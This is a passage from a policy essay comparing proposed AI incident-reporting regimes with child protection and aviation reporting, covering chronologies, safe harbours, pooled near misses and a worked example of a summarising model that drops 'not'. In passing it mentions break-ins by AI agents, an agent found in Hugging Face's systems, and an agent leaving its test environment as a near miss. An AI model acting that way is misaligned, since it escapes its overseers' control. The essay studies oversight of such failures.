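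The recipient of a report should reply and explain how it is treating the report, which none of the main AI reporting laws requires. Without a reply, a company that reports a fault may keep using the model because it believes engineers are already fixing it, much as Lancashire police assumed that others were dealing with their referrals. There is fairly good evidence that silence misleads senders, but nobody has shown that replies prevent deaths.

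### Records that others can match

Child protection provides little evidence that common identifiers help, because England is still testing its single number for children. AI incidents provide better evidence. For example, Hugging Face could see an agent in its systems but couldn't tell whose it was. Software is also easier to number than people, as long as the developer changes the number whenever it changes the model. Deployers would also need to record their own instructions and settings, because those may have caused the incident.

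Identifiers also stop duplicate reports from looking like separate events. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7 per cent that somebody else had already reported. Because the reports were matched, the duplicates added detail about the same collision instead of appearing as a new one.

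A chronology would show whoever assesses a new incident what had happened before it. Professionals seem to have overlooked that history in Sara Sharif's case. The template from Sidhu and colleagues has separate fields for when an incident began and when someone detected it, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. Together with the date of the report, these dates would show whether a company had been slow to notice a problem or slow to report it.

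Chronologies look most useful in hindsight, and they can also spread mistakes. If the first entry describes a fault as harmless, later readers may accept that judgement, as NASA's reviewers accepted the booster team's.

### Dissent and pooled near misses

Decision-makers rejected the more cautious view both in OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge user and before the Challenger launch. In England, a teacher who disagrees with the council about a referral should take the matter higher, but a reviewer at an AI company may have nobody to appeal to except the managers who made the decision. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published policies of 11 AI developers and found that four clearly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats legal protection for whistleblowers as a key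 way to make the industry more open.

Reporting a concern outside the company only helps if the recipient can judge the evidence independently. It also creates a privacy problem when the concern is about a user, because the employee would be disclosing that user's private conversation. The employee could begin by describing the case without naming the user.

The evidence that pooling anonymous data improves outcomes is stronger than the evidence for most of the other lessons. It comes from Cardiff's scheme for mapping violence, although Cambridge didn't get the same result. Pooling suits AI faults because one defect produces the same error repeatedly, and engineers can fix it without knowing who the users were. But pooling can't identify an individual user who is planning an attack. According to the AI Incident Database, AI companies repeat mistakes because they have no collective memory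 of past failures, which a pooled record could provide.

It is less certain whether AI companies would contribute reports. NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports since 1975. When American railways tried a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of them later left because they thought it ineffective.

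### How current proposals compare

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, makes seven recommendations in response to the recent break-ins by AI agents. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must keep. Governments would try out legal protection for companies that report early. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had done so, and the lessons would be shared with other companies.

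Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, favour creating an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks, energy companies and hospitals already use such centres to warn one another about cyberattacks. Gekker and colleagues argue that when one AI organisation discovers a failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. Their ranking of priorities comes from interviews and a workshop with industry leaders, officials and other experts. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

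GovAI, Gekker and colleagues, and Wei and Heim all want organisations to learn from near misses and see a place for legal protection, but they differ on how much reporting to make compulsory. GovAI wants a duty to report near misses, whereas Wei and Heim found that most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would limit mandatory reports to narrowly defined, severe events, because a broad duty may discourage participation or overwhelm officials with poor reports. New South Wales had this problem with child abuse reports and raised its threshold. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of a few clearly defined near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and provide a voluntary channel for the rest.

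Most of these proposals concentrate on getting information out of companies, but case reviews show that agencies can also mishandle the reports they receive. Bradford council received five referrals about Star Hobson and still closed her case. GovAI's plan to check on repairs would put pressure on the developer, but a good reporting law would also put pressure on the regulator by setting a deadline for its reply and requiring it to name an official responsible for each case.

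Governments have found it hard even to set up bodies to receive reports. The White House proposed an AI information-sharing centre in July 2025. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date. In July 2026 the White House announced that AI developers and essential services would share information about software weaknesses found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). By mid-August CISA had reduced the role of a related clearinghouse to sorting reports and removing duplicates (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

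IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing sharing centres, of which IT-ISAC is one. That would save time, but Gekker and colleagues object that general cybersecurity channels can't consistently capture failures specific to AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government clearinghouses don't deliver useful information in time. The criticism concerns cyberattacks, but a slow AI centre would also fail a deployer that needs to know the same day whether to switch a model off.

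### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike schools and clinics, AI developers compete, and a frank report may end up as evidence in a lawsuit. A neutral recipient can help with concerns about competition. Pilots trust NASA partly because it doesn't regulate airlines, and an AI centre could remove company names before passing reports on. But with so few leading developers, rivals might often guess who had sent a report. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily, because AI developers have been reluctant to share technical information and their products cause harm in many industries.

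Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle. The Internet Governance Project calls the legal barriers a myth, since US authorities have maintained for over two decades that legitimate sharing about cyber threats doesn't break antitrust law. That position may not cover discussions of how a company trained its next model, which could reveal commercial plans.

A more troubling difference is that the organisation reporting an AI incident may have caused the harm, whereas a teacher who reports a child's bruise did not. A developer's position is more like that of the Southport attacker's parents, who knew the most and had the most to lose by telling anyone. The best response is to collect reports from victims, deployers and outside evaluators as well, so that incidents can come to light even if the developer doesn't report them.

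Precise definitions also leave less room for evasion. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that exploited unclear rules by denying that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Some US states used to exempt encrypted data from the duty to disclose a breach, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole then received 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

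A fault in an AI model can also be present in every copy at once, whereas each child in danger needs separate protection. Sharing is therefore more valuable for AI, because one correct diagnosis can protect thousands of people. Delay is also more harmful, and the recipient may get many duplicate reports unless a common incident number links them.

A chronology of an AI risk is useful more for picking out the events that matter than for remembering them, because AI companies can keep word-for-word logs, while social workers depend on notes and memory. A complete log may be too long for anyone to read, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Different companies also often hold different parts of the record. Schnurr notes that a company using a model through an online connection typically can't see the logs at the model's end.

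Logs also exist only if somebody keeps them. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately document less, which supports GovAI's call for rules on what to preserve. Those rules would reduce users' privacy, because logs contain what users typed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that researchers have recovered sensitive information even from supposedly anonymised data.

Finally, a detailed report of how someone defeated a model's safeguards can help an attacker do the same, whereas a nurse's note about a bruise doesn't help an abuser. The centre could send the details only to people who can repair the fault and give everyone else a general warning. This works best when the repair is quick. Engineers can patch many software flaws, but Wei and Heim point out that unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove, so the details may remain dangerous for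 longer.

Gekker and colleagues warn that a central store of such reports would be an attractive target for theft, as do commentators cited by Faegre Drinker. The centre could instead hold a short index of incidents and require each developer to keep the sensitive details.

### Safe harbours and their price

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports an incident. Fear of those consequences seems to discourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report for use in court. Physicians may not do what they say in a survey, and an AI company has far more money at stake. But NASA's system also offers some protection from enforcement to people who report incidents.

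Protecting those who report incidents from punishment weakens accountability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules on AI companies. Some evidence suggests that accountability also protects people. Wei and Heim describe a study in which identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent after states required companies to report cyber incidents to the attorney general, possibly because the companies became more careful. But they also found that few reporting systems successfully combine learning with punishment, because people who expect a fine tend not to volunteer information.

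IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes pairing safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A narrow safe harbour could stop victims from using a company's candid early report in court but still let them sue over the incident on the basis of the logs. A company that reported late, lied or destroyed records would lose this protection. Even a narrow safe harbour could hurt victims, since the early report might be the only document showing what the company knew at the time.

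Near misses avoid most of that difficulty because nobody was injured, so the protection can't weaken a victim's case. It would be sensible to run the trial that GovAI recommends on near misses. A separate, mandatory channel without the same protection could handle reports of serious harm, and the company should still have to tell the people affected.

### Three small faults

Suppose a model sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long scanned documents. Three organisations in the EU use version 4.1 of this model, each through a different software supplier. Their staff catch every mistake before it hurts anyone, so none is reportable.

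| Day | Under present rules | Under the arrangements above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A school caterer finds a summary that wrongly lists a meal as safe for a child with a nut allergy. A clerk corrects it and tells nobody. | The clerk sends a short report "for information" to a sharing centre, with the model version. The centre replies that nobody is investigating yet. |
| 4 | A factory finds a summary with an instruction to restart a machine that the fitter had said not to restart. The supplier changes the software for that customer only. | The factory reports the error. The centre links it to the first report and tells both senders. |
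| 9 | A housing association finds a summary that describes a dangerous boiler as safe. It fills in the developer's feedback form and gets an automatic reply. | A third matching report triggers a request "for action" to a named engineer at the developer. |
| 12 | Nothing happens. | The engineer reproduces the fault. The developer warns every supplier that uses version 4.1, and the centre updates the three senders. |
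| 30 | A holiday park relies on a summary of a boiler inspection, and carbon monoxide puts a guest in intensive care. | The park has had the warning from its supplier and reads the original inspection report. |

Under present rules, an AI regulator might never learn even of the poisoning. The park has no duty under the AI Act to report it, and may blame only the boiler. If the model is one of the most capable, its developer must report serious harm to the EU's AI Office, but only after the developer learns that the model was involved.

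The better outcome isn't guaranteed either, because the developer has to warn a supplier, the supplier has to warn the park, and somebody at the park has to read the warning and change what they do. If the supplier has an old email address for the park, the warning may not arrive, and the guest would be no safer.

The arrangements would also produce false alarms. Suppose 20,000 organisations use version 4.1, and each sends one report every 100 days about something that turns out to be trivial. The centre then receives 2,000 trivial reports in ten days. The table below shows how many types of fault would collect enough reports to trigger an investigation by chance, if the reports were spread evenly at random among the types.

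| How the centre sorts reports | Triggered by two reports | Triggered by three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 500 broad types, such as "wrong summary" | About 454 | About 381 |
| 10,000 narrow types, such as "drops 'not' from scanned text" | About 175 | About 11 |

With broad types, a cluster of three reports is almost no evidence of a real fault. With narrow types, the developer would investigate about 11 false clusters along with the real one. If each takes an engineer a day, that is a modest amount of work to prevent a poisoning. Acting after two reports would have caught the fault on day 4, five days sooner, but would also have produced about 175 false clusters every ten days. Real reports would bunch around common complaints, so there would probably be more false clusters than estimated here.

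The centre can expect far fewer coincidental clusters if reports include the model version. Suppose five versions are in use, each generating as many trivial reports as version 4.1. There would be about 57 coincidental clusters of three across all five if every report included the version, but about 800 if none did and the centre had to pool the reports.

Narrow types also have a drawback, because they depend on people describing the same fault in the same way. The caterer might file its report under allergies, the factory under machinery and the housing association under gas safety. The centre would then miss the cluster unless somebody read all three reports and noticed the missing word.
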